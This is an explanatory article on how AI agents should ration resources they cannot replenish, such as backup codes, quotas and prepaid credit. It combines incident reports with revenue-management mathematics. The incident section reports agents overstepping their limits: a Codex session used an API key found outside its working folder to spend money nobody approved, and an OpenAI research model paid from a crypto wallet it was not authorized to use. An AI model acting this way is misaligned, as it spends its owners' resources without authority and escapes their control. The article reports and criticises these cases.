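# How autonomous agents should budget resources they cannot replenish

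## Which resources an agent cannot replenish

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that read or change things outside the model. A tool call might run a web search, send an email or pay an invoice. Between calls, the model writes out its reasoning and plans the next step. Providers measure what the model reads and writes in tokens (fragments of words) and usually charge by the token. According to GitHub's *Usage-based billing for individuals*, a quick question to Copilot, the company's coding assistant, may cost a fraction of a cent, while a long agent session across many files costs much more.

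Tokens are the most visible resource an agent uses up, and often the easiest to replace. An agent also uses up things like backup codes for an account, a monthly search quota, or the few wrong passwords a website allows before it locks the account. A *consumable* is a resource whose units each work only once. The *stock* is what remains unspent, whether units, money or quota. A stock is *non-renewable* for an agent if the agent cannot replace it by itself, in time and within its authority. The same backup codes can therefore be renewable for one agent and non-renewable for another.

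### Backup codes

Many services ask for a second proof of identity after the password, often a code from the owner's phone. In case the owner loses the phone, the service generates a short list of backup codes to print or write down. The US standards institute NIST calls these look-up secrets, and its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* require services to accept each code only once. An older NIST guide, *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers*, identifies this as their main disadvantage, because someone has to issue a new set after a fixed number of logins.

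Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, gives out ten backup codes and, according to its help page *Backup codes*, prompts the user to download a new list after the tenth is used. According to a companion page, *Issues with backup codes*, the new list appears during the login that uses the last code, and a user who fails to copy it and has no other sign-in method on file must delete the account, wait 24 hours and create it again. If an agent uses the tenth code, the new list appears in the agent's session, and the owner is left with ten used codes unless the agent saves the new ones and passes them on.

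Google lets a signed-in user generate ten new backup codes at any time, even if most of the old ones are unused, but the new set automatically deactivates the old one (*Sign in with backup codes*). An agent with an open session could therefore replenish its own supply, but doing so would invalidate the owner's printed copy and leave the owner with no working codes.

GitHub's account recovery rules are strict. A user who has lost both the phone and the recovery codes may still get in with a passkey or security key, or can request a review based on a previously verified device, an SSH key or an access token. The review can take up to three business days. According to GitHub's *Recovering your account if you lose your 2FA credentials*, a user with none of these loses access permanently, and support staff will not restore it. The user can do little more than move the email address from the lost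 account to a new one. On a website that runs on the Silverstripe content-management system, by contrast, a locked-out user can ask the site administrator to email a link that resets both the password and the second factor, according to Silverstripe's *Regaining access when locked out*.

Whether an agent can replenish a resource therefore depends very little on the size of the list. Time matters as much as the rules do, and so does authority. A wait of three business days may be a nuisance for a hobby project but a disaster for someone who has to publish a security fix tonight. An agent asked to sort the mail may be technically able to click the button for new codes without having the authority to do so.

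### What a failed attempt costs

Mistyping a backup code doesn't use it up, since only a successful login retires a code, but it does count toward the number of wrong attempts the service allows. Where its rules require a limit on guessing, NIST generally allows at most 100 consecutive failures before the service must disable that sign-in method, and the user then has to register it again. For a PIN that unlocks a device or key, the maximum is 10. A successful login should reset the failure count, so the allowance, unlike the supply of codes, can be restored. Login.gov restores it after a wait, which *Why is my account locked?* gives as 10 minutes after too many wrong passwords or codes and six hours after too many attempts at identity verification. The lock applies to the account, so an agent that keeps retrying also locks out its owner.

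Data services differ on whether failed requests count against a quota. SerpApi, which sells search results, does not charge for searches that fail or return an error, according to its *Simple Pricing*, but a successful search that finds nothing counts in full. Google deducts at least one unit of quota for every request to YouTube's API, including invalid ones. An agent's failed retries therefore use up its YouTube quota but not its SerpApi quota.

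### Quotas that reset, allowances that expire, accounts that refill

A backup code generally stays valid until someone uses it or replaces the list, but a monthly quota expires. GitHub resets Copilot's included credits to the full amount at midnight UTC on the first of each month and cancels any left over. Sensible spending therefore depends on the date as well as the balance, because an agent that wastes a credit on the 2nd may miss it for four weeks, while a credit saved on the 31st is worth nothing the next morning.

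Other allowances expire without coming back. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has usage limits, and the company sometimes gives customers a "banked reset", a one-time voucher that restores the main limits to 100%. Under the rules current in November 2026, each offer sets its own expiry date, and resets earned by referring other customers expire after 30 days unless the offer states another deadline. According to OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex*, the user can redeem a reset by hand once a covered allowance has dropped below 80%. A voucher recovers 21 percentage points if used at 79% and 95 points if used at 5%, so it is usually better to wait, as long as the voucher is used before it expires. Luck also matters, because OpenAI occasionally resets everyone in a selected group for free and does not give back vouchers redeemed just before.

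The customer can also turn on a setting that lets Codex redeem resets itself once 10% or less of the main allowance remains. The agent can then renew its usage, but each renewal uses up a reset, which is scarcer. OpenAI does not count a reset as used if it restores nothing, but it will not replace one that someone used by accident.

Some accounts are refilled automatically from a payment card. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the system by default buys more prepaid credit when a developer's balance falls below a threshold. The developer can set a monthly limit on these automatic purchases, but the agent can still spend any credit already in the account. Access may also continue for a while after the credit runs out, with the shortfall deducted from the next purchase. Unused credit expires after a year (180 days for purchases in Japan after November 13,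 2026).

SerpApi offers a similar option, which renews the subscription early when the searches run out. An agent with this option can replenish its searches but not the money that pays for them. The $25 plan includes 1,000 searches a month at up to 200 an hour, so an agent stuck in a loop could use up a month's searches in five hours and start a second month at the owner's expense.

A spending allowance refills only when the period ends or someone with more authority acts. GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing* describes company accounts in which a user who hits a limit stays blocked until the next billing cycle or until an administrator raises the limit. Copilot does not fall back on a cheaper model. Limits on individual users are *hard caps*, meaning they always stop the spending. Limits on departments and on the whole company stop it only if an administrator turns on an option that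 is off by default. An *advisory limit* is weaker still, because the agent knows about it but nothing outside the agent enforces it.

Payments and messages are less like a stock, because the agent uses up the chance to act differently. Under OpenAI's *Service credit terms*, all sales are final and credit is not refundable except where the law requires it, although the company's billing page allows exceptions such as a verified billing error. Messages are even harder to take back. Posting a YouTube comment through the API uses 50 units of quota and deleting it uses another 50, out of a default 10,000 a day for most operations. Google restores the quota at midnight Pacific time, but people may have read the comment before the agent deleted it.

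| Resource | What uses a unit | Does a failed attempt use one? | Who can refill it, and when | What running out causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup codes | A successful login with the code | No, but it may use up a login attempt | Login.gov, after the tenth code; at Google, the signed-in user at any time | Slow recovery; at GitHub, permanent loss if no other method remains |
| Login attempts | A wrong password or code | Yes, only failures count | A successful login, or a wait of minutes to hours | A lockout that also hits the owner |
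| Monthly quotas | A request, or the tokens it consumes | Not at SerpApi; yes for YouTube's daily quota | The provider on a fixed date, or the customer by paying | Work stops, or paid usage begins |
| Prepaid credit | Tokens the model processes | Yes, if the model processed tokens before the task failed | The account holder, or a stored card automatically | Requests fail, sometimes after a delay and a negative balance |
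| Spending allowance | Each charge against it | Only if the attempt incurs a charge | An administrator, or the next billing cycle | A block or, without a hard cap, further charges |
| Irreversible payments | A completed payment | No, though a payment that seems to have failed may have gone through | Nobody by right; the recipient may agree to a refund | The money is unavailable for anything else |
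| Sent messages | Delivery to a reader | Not if nothing arrives, though the request may still use quota | Nobody; the sender can only delete or correct | The reader may already have acted on it |

### Budget and cost

A *budget* is the most an agent may spend, and *cost* is what it actually spends. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this distinction for agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each tool i has a budget bᵢ, the maximum number of calls, and the number of calls the agent actually makes on a question, cᵢ, must satisfy cᵢ ≤ bᵢ. The cost can be far below the budget. With a budget of 100 calls for each tool, a standard agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 14 searches and 1.4 page visits per question, at a cost of 9.9 cents.

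To get that figure in cents, Liu and colleagues add up everything the agent consumed at its market price:

total cost = token cost + Σ cᵢ × Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is the price of one call to tool i. This works well for searches, which have a price list. It would work badly for backup codes, because the price of using one is zero. What the owner loses is the future value of having one more code in the drawer (economists call this the *shadow price*), and no invoice includes it. An agent that minimised total cost as the formula defines it would treat the codes as free.

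*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a second distinction, based on where the spending happens. An agent's *internal budget* covers the model's computation, chiefly tokens. Its *external budget* covers what its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or inventory. Internal spending is one running total with one cap, while external spending has several totals, each with its own limit, and the agent must stay within every limit. In the paper's warehouse simulation, which is built from business data, the agent has limits on dollars, weeks and storage space. These quantities also affect each other. More inventory brings in more revenue but fills the building, and borrowing provides cash now but requires repayments later.

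This scheme would list backup codes as an external resource with a limit of ten. It doesn't record whether a resource can be replenished. Tokens are internal, and the credit that pays for them may refill from a card overnight, but a used backup code may never be replaced. An agent under pressure to save tokens might well use a backup code instead of taking several steps to find the normal way to log in, which would leave its owner with one fewer code.

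### Silent depletion

*Silent depletion* happens when a stock runs down without timely warning to the person who depends on it. In ordinary overspending, an agent exceeds its budget, and the excess normally appears on the bill of whoever pays for the agent. Silent depletion can happen even when every expenditure is within its limit. The loss comes later, often to someone other than the payer, when that person needs a unit of the stock.

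Suppose an agent compiles a weekly report from its owner's GitHub account. It has no access to the owner's phone, so it signs in each Monday with a single-use recovery code. Every report arrives on time and the agent never exceeds its weekly budget, but when the project ends, at most one recovery code is left. A year later the owner loses the phone, tries the printed codes and finds that they fail one after another. Unless the owner set up another recovery method, the account is lost.

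Shared quotas cause a milder version of this problem. Companies that buy Copilot pool the credits from all their licences, so one person's use affects how much others have left (GitHub, *Managing AI credits*). A single automated agent session can use a disproportionate share early in the month (GitHub, *Getting started with budget controls*). In June 2026 GitHub added an optional cap for each department, because without one a department can spend credits that came with another department's licences (GitHub, *Cost centers now support AI credit pools*, 2026). The second department may find out only when its own requests fail or start to cost extra.

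Warnings that a resource is running low help only if they reach the right person. According to *Printable codes*, the language nonprofit SIL's account software starts suggesting that users print a new set of backup codes when three remain. That is early enough to act on, but if an agent does all the signing in, the agent presumably gets the suggestion instead of the owner. Records can also leave the owner uninformed. OpenAI's history of banked resets goes back 30 days and doesn't show who or what triggered each one, so an owner who finds a reset missing has to search the recent conversation with Codex to find out whether the agent used it.

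## How deployed agents have overspent

Overspending usually produces a bill, so it leaves more evidence than silent depletion does. In six recent incidents, agents kept spending when they should have stopped or asked. All six involve money, or tokens that stand for money, and none involves backup codes or login attempts. The quality of the evidence varies. One developer published billing figures and extracts from the agent's transcript, while the OECD's database entry on a botched cryptocurrency transfer relies on an AI-written summary.

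### Treating a working key as permission

*My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), by a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112, gives the most detailed account. dev112 reports that in mid-July 2026, ten Codex sessions were working through a large batch of images and videos. They ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which covers a certain amount of use for a fixed fee, and each had instructions to keep going until its share was complete. The instructions forbade using the ChatGPT website but not OpenAI's metered API, through which programs can call the company's models for a fee per token. dev112 had not planned to use the API, so had not thought to forbid it.

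One session nevertheless wrote four programs that sent the work to the metered API and a fifth to check the results. The programs read an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge, from the configuration file of dev112's own application. dev112 first said this file was in the session's working folder, but later corrected this to say it was several levels up, at the root of the project. The file also held a key for Google's Gemini, which the programs could use as an alternative, and OpenAI and Google both charged for the calls. On July 19 (UTC) OpenAI recorded 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens, at a cost of about $453. dev112 could not work out how much the programs' Gemini calls cost, because the live application used the same Gemini key.

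The agent should have stopped before the first of those requests. Until then its work had drawn on a fixed-price subscription, but each of these requests added about 24 cents to a bill that nobody had agreed to pay. Beforehand, the agent checked only that the route was open, by looking up the network address of OpenAI's API server, and did not ask dev112 whether it could spend money.

According to the post, the subscription limit came before the workaround, but the line numbers that dev112 cites from the transcript suggest the reverse. The first program's design is in lines 1 to 17, the server check is at line 1,096, and the limit notice is in the last few lines of a file of about 4,440 lines. Around line 1,100, the session was still writing its next program while it waited for the API to answer. It could hardly have done that with the subscription exhausted, because the same subscription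 paid for the model. The file may be out of order, or someone may have resumed the session after it hit an earlier limit. In a reply, dev112 repeats that the programs came after the notice.

Which instruction would have prevented the spending depends on whether the agent reached a limit before it took the paid route. If it did, the notice offered a choice between buying more credits and waiting until July 25, and the agent should have left that choice to dev112. If it took the paid route before reaching any limit, an instruction to stop at the limit would have come too late, and only a ban on paid calls would have helped. dev112's new instructions tell the agent to stop at the limit and also ban paid calls.

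dev112 discovered the charges on the billing dashboard. Codex's own log contained none of the 1,917 requests, because the programs ran as separate processes and Codex registered only that it had started a script. OpenAI can log requests on its side too, but dev112 had not switched that on, and the setting does not work retroactively. When OpenAI's support staff asked for the identifiers of a few requests, dev112 had none to send. They closed the case without compensation, although OpenAI later wrote on the forum that it was reviewing the matter.

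Other developers on the forum disagreed about who was at fault. One saw a governance gap because Codex had treated access to a billable key as authority to spend. Another called it user error and compared the exposed key to a house key left under a rug. A third pointed out that when one way of connecting to GitHub fails, Codex tries another, which is often what the user wants. dev112 accepted responsibility for the setup but replied that switching between GitHub connections costs nothing. It seems right to draw the line there, since persistence is useful as long as the alternatives are free, and an agent that asked before trying each one would not be much help. dev112 had expected Codex to ask before spending because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had always done so in dev112's experience.

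An internal research model at OpenAI did something similar on June 26, 2026, in a case the company itself disclosed. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a model that was updating a crypto trading app and had to test it on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum network where transactions still carry a fee, payable in test tokens. The model tried to get free tokens, failed, and then paid from a wallet that already held some, although it was not authorized to collect or spend them. It should have reported back when it could not get the free ones. The tokens had little real-world value, so a limit in dollars would not have caught the problem.

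### Retrying without limit

An AI agent ran up a bill of about $50,000 for a global financial-services provider after failing to process one corrupted database entry (Pogorelec, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, 2026). The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security subsidiary Mandiant. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), the company had given the agent direct access to read and change its billing databases so that it could reconcile anomalies in its accounts. When the agent came to a corrupted null value (a null normally marks a missing entry), the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour.

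That is over four calls a second, at an average of roughly $3.30 each. Retrying often makes sense because a busy server may respond a second later, but it doesn't fix a corrupted value. After a few identical failures, the agent should have passed the record to a person. Churchill would have the agent stop sooner, at the first error it cannot resolve, with a limit on the number of calls as a backstop. A limit of 200 calls would have kept the loss to about $670 at the average price.

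The agent's loop also disrupted live business transactions, which was possible only because the company had let it change the databases directly. Churchill, whose company Workloft runs its own agents, argues that the task required permission to read the accounts and, at most, to propose corrections. Churchill also blames the specification, because nobody had told the agent what its limits were. The specification was at fault, but so was the agent's judgement, since a human bookkeeper would hardly need a rule against trying the same fix thousands of times.

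Somebody eventually caught the loop, but Churchill does not say who or how. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the bill or find out whether the cloud provider waived any of it.

### Renting far more than the job needs

*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an incident on DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the routing techniques that connect the real internet. On May 9, 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. Its user, JertLinc, had asked it to join the network and compile an index of it. The agent had to finish before its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, expired the following week.

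The agent's instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it. When members pointed it to the registration guide, it replied that it needed its user's explicit permission. It seems to have had no comparable rule about renting servers. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) reports that it set up five servers, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. It planned to scan at 20 gigabits per second, with capacity in reserve, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done.

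More speed would not have made a complete scan possible. Lan Tian includes a calculation for fd00::/8, a block of 2¹²⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁶) internet addresses set aside for private networks. A 20-gigabit connection can send roughly 30 million of the smallest packets per second, so trying each address once would take about 10²¹ years. A practical index has to start from addresses already known to be in use, and a cheap server can handle those. One DN42 member wondered whether public routing data and registry tools already covered most of what the agent was looking for, though another doubted that all of the data was public. The agent could have asked about this before renting anything.

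The size of the servers explains only part of the bill. Spread over five servers and 24 hours, $6,531 comes to about $54 per server per hour, whereas AWS charges a few dollars an hour for a machine of that size. Cross's explanation, which fits these figures, is that the agent ran into errors during deployment and reran the same setup template each time, creating duplicate servers and load balancers (systems that spread traffic among servers). The article needs some caution because it names Lan Tian, a bystander, as the agent's operator, when the agent worked for JertLinc. But if the explanation is right, the agent missed two chances to stop. It could have estimated the cost before renting the first server, and cleaned up and asked for help after the first failed deployment.

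Members of DN42 noticed the agent on the first day, but they had no reason to protect its budget. One suspected a scam, partly because of the talk of deadlines. According to Lan Tian's post, others tried to mislead the agent, waste its AWS traffic and trap it in endless machine-generated text. An agent that works in public may therefore have to budget for people who deliberately try to increase its spending.

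The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30. According to Cross, AWS later reduced this to $1,894, and the operator asked the DN42 community for donations. Lan Tian probably meant the word "bankrupted" in the post's title as a joke, because the post is filed under "Fun".

### Mistaking thousands for millions

Lobstar Wilde, an autonomous trading bot created by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, held memecoins, which are crypto tokens whose price depends mostly on their popularity. When someone on social media asked the bot for a small donation, it sent everything it had. The OECD incident database entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* puts the value at $441,000.

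The bot reportedly sent about 52.4 million tokens when it apparently meant to send about 52,000. At the price implied by the OECD figure, 52,000 tokens were worth about $440, a plausible small donation. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, the bot misread the request, but a factor of a thousand looks more like a mistake with units or decimal places. In either case, comparing the gift with the bot's balance would have caught the error, because the gift was as large as the entire balance. The bot had to do this before sending the tokens, since a sender cannot reverse a blockchain transfer. Anyone could see the transfer on the blockchain, so nobody had to wait for a bill to discover it.

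The $441,000 is a paper value, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the market price at the time. Selling that many tokens of a small coin drives its price down, so the recipient probably made well below $441,000. The bot's loss was probably also well below that figure, because it could not have sold the tokens at the full price either.

Some people also suspected that the episode was staged. Memecoins depend on attention, so the publicity may have benefited anyone who still held the token. That would be a motive, but it doesn't prove the episode was staged. If it was, the transfer is not evidence of how agents handle units.

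### Relying on alerts to stop spending

dev112's account did have limits in place. The organization had set a spending limit of $600 a month, with alerts at 80% and 100%, and a monthly cap of $600 on automatic purchases of credit. July still closed at $812.47. While the agent's programs were running, OpenAI's billing system charged the card three times, for a total of $329.25, to refill the credit they were using up. dev112 could not see how OpenAI applies the limit, but concluded that it had behaved like a notification. In that case it was only an advisory limit.

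Even a hard cap might not have stopped the agent. Without the agent's $453, the July bill would have been about $359. If the organization had spent less than $147 before July 19, all of the agent's calls would have fitted under the $600 limit. The cap would then have taken effect later in the month and blocked dev112's application. When an agent and a live product share an allowance, a cap limits the total bill, but the agent can still use up the money the product needs.

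Alerts can also arrive too late to help. Wiggers, in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, reports a warning from practitioners that cloud billing lags agents' spending by about a day. With that delay, an alert about the DN42 agent would have arrived at about the time its operator shut it down, and one about the accounting agent would have arrived most of a day after the loop had done its damage. A late alert is just as little help against theft. Wiggers also describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill in one day after attackers extracted its access keys and used them to run Anthropic's Claude models.

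AWS sells a DevOps Agent that investigates problems in a customer's systems. Gandha and Mishra, two AWS account managers, write in *Setting Up Real-Time Budget Alerts for AWS DevOps Agent Usage* that the agent costs $0.0083 per second of work and has no built-in spending cap or alert. They explain how to build an alarm that sends a message when a day's use passes a threshold, but someone still has to read the message and act on it.

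Classmethod's *When Generating Amazon GuardDuty Sample Findings Resulted in a $200 Charge* (2026), a first-hand account, describes how easily such an agent can start working. GuardDuty is Amazon's threat-detection service, which can produce sample warnings for testing. The author had recently tested a connection between GuardDuty and the DevOps Agent, and later generated the samples to see whether Amazon had added any new types. The samples set off the agent, which ran up about $200 in charges. At $0.0083 a second, that would pay for almost seven hours of work on threats that did not exist. The agent should have checked whether the warnings were real before starting its first investigation.

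### How the causes overlap

The incidents have five main causes, and several incidents have more than one. Even if the DN42 agent had chosen small servers, for example, it would still have created new ones each time it retried.

| Cause | Where it appears | A question that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating access to a credential as permission to spend | Codex session, Sepolia wallet | Has anyone with authority agreed to this use? |
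| Retrying without limit | Accounting agent and, according to Cross, the DN42 agent | Has anything changed since the last failure? |
| Mistaking units | Lobstar Wilde, if the transfer was genuine | Does the amount make sense beside the request and the balance? |
| Choosing oversized resources | DN42 agent | What would the smallest adequate option cost? |
| Trusting alerts to stop spending | Codex session | Does spending fail at the limit, or does someone just get a message? |

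An agent could ask most of these questions itself, but the account holder has to find out whether a limit really stops spending, preferably before the agent starts. The DevOps Agent case fits the table badly because the agent had a valid trigger, worked at the normal price and had no limit to exceed. The mistake was connecting a free source of test warnings to a service that charges by the second.

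The causes also need different remedies. A cap on the number of calls would have limited the accounting agent but would not have helped with Lobstar Wilde, which lost everything in one transfer. Moving the API key out of reach would have stopped the Codex session's programs, but the DN42 agent needed its AWS key to do its job, so its operator would have had to restrict what the key could buy.

### What incident reports cannot show about frequency

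Published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents overspend, because a case becomes public only if someone notices it and decides to write about it. Suppose agents carry out N runs, a share p of them overspend, people notice a share d of those, and they publish a share r of the cases they notice. The expected number of published cases is then

published cases = N × p × d × r

Six published cases could come from 60 incidents of which one in ten became public, or from 6,000 of which one in a thousand did. Even if the true number of incidents were known, calculating the rate p would also require the number of runs. dev112's batch can't be used to estimate p either. One of its ten sessions is known to have overspent, but dev112 wrote about the batch because of that session.

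The cases that become public are not typical, because a $6,531 bill for scanning a hobby network makes a better story than an agent wasting $8. Some of those who publish cases also have a stake in the subject. Mandiant, for example, sells security services, though that does not make its case untrue.

The chance that anyone notices overspending depends on the resource. Wasted money usually appears on a bill within weeks, but an owner might not discover that a backup code has been used until years later, and may not connect it with an agent. A lack of published cases would therefore be weak evidence that agents don't use up backup codes.

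Surveys avoid part of the problem because they also reach people who would never have written a post. Cross cites an April 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which found that most companies using AI agents had at least one incident with them in the previous year. More than a third of the incidents led directly to a financial loss. But a company with one incident in a million runs counts the same toward that majority as a company with one every day, and people can only report incidents they noticed. To estimate a rate per task, researchers have to give agents known tasks and budgets and record every run, including those without incidents.

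## Deciding whether to spend a unit now

Before spending a unit, an agent should compare what the unit would achieve now with what it could achieve later. The agent that used up its owner's recovery codes on weekly reports stayed within its budget but ignored what the codes might be worth later. An airline analyst and two environmental economists worked on versions of this comparison in the early 1970s, and their answers apply to backup codes with few changes.

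### The shadow price

Suppose an agent has k codes left and t logins to complete, including the current one. Using a code on a login has a value v, measured against the best alternative that doesn't use a code. An important login can therefore have a low v if, for example, the owner is awake and can approve it by phone. The agent knows v for the current login, but only how likely each value is for later ones.

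Let V(k, t) be the total value the agent can expect if it makes every decision as well as possible. If it spends a code now, it gains v and continues with k − 1 codes and t − 1 logins. If it saves the code, it gains nothing now and continues with k codes and t − 1 logins. It should take the better option, so

V(k, t) = E[max(v + V(k − 1, t − 1), V(k, t − 1))]

where E means the average over the possible values of v. V(0, t) and V(k, 0) are both zero, because the agent gains nothing once it has run out of codes or logins. Rearranging the two options shows that spending is better when

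v > V(k, t − 1) − V(k − 1, t − 1)

The right-hand side is the shadow price, the expected future value lost by having one code fewer. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) derives the same equation for an airline that must accept or refuse each booking as it arrives, with the fare in place of v and seats in place of codes.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of logins are routine and worth 1, and 20% are urgent and worth 10. The average login is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. Three logins remain, and the calculation starts from the last one.

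With one code and one login left, the agent has no reason to save, so V(1, 1) = 2.8. With two logins left, a saved code is worth 2.8. That is more than a routine login and less than an urgent one, so the agent saves the code on a routine login and spends it on an urgent one:

V(1, 2) = 0.8 × 2.8 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.24

With three logins left, a saved code is worth 4.24 and the same reasoning gives

V(1, 3) = 0.8 × 4.24 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.392

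An agent that spends its code at the first of three logins has an expected value of 2.8. A patient agent saves the code for an urgent login, which is worth 10. If all three logins are routine, which happens 51.2% of the time, it uses the code on the last one for a value of 1. Its expected value is therefore 0.488 × 10 + 0.512 × 1 = 5.392.

With two codes and two logins left, the agent can use a code on both, so V(2, 2) = 5.6. With three logins left, a routine login offers 1 + V(1, 2) = 5.24 if the agent spends and 5.6 if it saves, so it should save. An urgent login offers 10 + 4.24 = 14.24, so it should spend. Therefore

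V(2, 3) = 0.8 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 14.24 = 7.328

Spending both codes at the first two logins would yield 5.6.

| Codes left | Logins left | Expected value | Shadow price at this login |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.392 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.328 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.4 | 0 |

The shadow price is lower when the agent has more codes or fewer logins left. Van Ryzin and Talluri state both properties as a general result for the airline model. With three codes for three logins, the price is zero because the agent can't run short. *ERRAND* (2026), a paper on maintaining an agent's memory within a budget, similarly concludes that when the budget is ample, ranking the possible uses adds nothing, and the agent can approve every use that meets a minimum standard.

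The agent has to recalculate the threshold as it goes. If it kept the threshold fixed at 4.24, it would refuse even the last routine login, and its expected value would drop from 5.392 to 4.88. A threshold fixed too low does more damage. Van Ryzin and Talluri call a static threshold "somewhat dangerous" because the seller would sell any number of seats at any fare above it.

Researchers already use shadow prices to ration the tokens language models use. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) divides a fixed number of tokens among many queries by searching for a single price per token. At each trial price, the method calculates how many tokens to give each query and drops any query whose value is less than the price of its tokens. It raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if tokens are left over.

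*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) uses a shadow price to choose which model handles each task. Using a backup code consumes a predictable amount, but the cost of a model's response is unknown until it arrives, and one long response can use up the remaining budget. The method therefore adds a safety margin that grows with retries and with spending beyond the task's allowance.

### Leftover codes, expiry dates and an unknown end

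Even when calculated perfectly, the basic rule can lead to silent depletion. If there are at least as many logins as codes, an agent that follows it will use every code by the end, because the rule gives leftover codes no value.

The remedy is to replace V(k, 0) = 0 with V(k, 0) = g(k), the value to the owner of having k codes left when the agent's work is done. The threshold at the last login is then g(k) − g(k − 1), the value to the owner of keeping one more code. If the agent has one code left and it is worth 4 to the owner, the thresholds at the three logins are 6.16, 5.2 and 4, and the agent never spends it on a routine login. If the code is worth 30, because without it the owner might lose the account for good, the threshold is 30 at all three logins and the agent should not spend it even on an urgent one.

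Expiry lowers a unit's shadow price. If the only code stops working after the second of the three logins, the agent should count two logins instead of three, and the first threshold falls from 4.24 to 2.8. For the same reason, Copilot's monthly credits have almost no shadow price on the last evening of the month. If the expiry date is unpredictable, for example because the owner might generate a new list of codes, which would cancel the old one, the agent should multiply the future value of a code by the probability that it will still work.

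The same adjustment handles a project that could end at any time. Suppose the agent has one code, and after each login there is a probability q of another. If it saves the code for an urgent login, its expected value W satisfies

W = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × q × W

which gives W = 2 / (1 − 0.8q). For q = 2/3 the agent can expect three logins on average, W is about 4.29, and the threshold stays at qW, about 2.86, instead of falling login by login. An agent that learned the number of logins at the start would average about 4.86. The difference comes from projects without a single urgent login, where only the informed agent knows when to use the code on a routine one. Saving is still the better policy as long as q is above about 36%.

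Often nobody can supply a figure like q. In *Online Resource Allocation under Horizon Uncertainty*, Balseiro, Kroer and Kumar (2022) assume that the decision maker knows only a minimum and a maximum number of requests. Their method sets a spending target for each moment, raises the price when spending runs ahead of the target and lowers it when spending falls behind. They show that the share of the best possible reward this method guarantees shrinks only with the logarithm of the ratio of maximum to minimum, and that no method can do much better. If the decision maker instead guesses a number in between and plans for it, the guaranteed share may shrink with the square root of that ratio.

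If the longest plausible project is 100 times as long as the shortest, the square root is 10 and the logarithm is about 4.6, so the guarantees are very roughly a tenth and a fifth, though the exact constants differ. Without a minimum and a maximum, no method can guarantee any fixed share. Balseiro and colleagues also let the decision maker add a forecast and state how much to trust it. This is useful for agents, which Lin and colleagues found to be poor at forecasting their remaining needs.

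### How airlines protect seats

Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed in *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005) that airlines should maximise the revenue from each flight instead of the number of passengers. He considered two groups of customers. Holidaymakers book early at a discount fare p₂, and business travellers book late at the full fare p₁. The airline has to decide how many early bookings to accept before it knows how many business travellers will book.

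Suppose x seats are left when someone asks for a discount ticket. If the airline refuses, it will sell that seat at full fare only if at least x business travellers turn up. Littlewood's rule is therefore to accept the discount booking if

p₂ ≥ p₁ × P(D₁ ≥ x)

where D₁ is the number of business travellers and P means probability. The right-hand side is the shadow price of a seat. For example, suppose the full fare is $500, the discount fare is $200, and business demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The airline should then keep about 43 seats for business travellers. If the discount fare rises to $300, it should keep about 37, fewer than the expected demand, because an empty seat now wastes a better fare. American Airlines estimated that the descendants of this method earned it an extra $1.4 billion over three years from around 1988, according to van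 Ryzin and Talluri.

For the backup codes, as long as there are fewer codes than logins, the shadow price works out as

1 + 9 × P(at least k of the later logins are urgent)

With two codes and three logins, the probability that both later logins are urgent is 0.04, which gives the 1.36 in the table. Littlewood's formula would give 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, so the agent would spend a code on a routine login. The answers differ because Littlewood assumes that all the discount customers come first, so an unsold seat can only go to a business traveller, whereas a saved code can still be used for a routine login later.

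### The value of waiting to find out

The shadow price of 4.24 for a single code has two parts. If the agent had to choose in advance which later login would get the code, the code would be worth 2.8, the value of an average login. It is worth another 1.44 because the agent can look at each login before deciding.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified this extra value in decisions about wild land. A developer who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness. If people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth, comparing today's best estimates of the benefits understates the case for waiting, even if no one dislikes risk. Economists call this value quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997),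 in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, returned to the concept after Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on business investment raised the question of how it related to their own option value.

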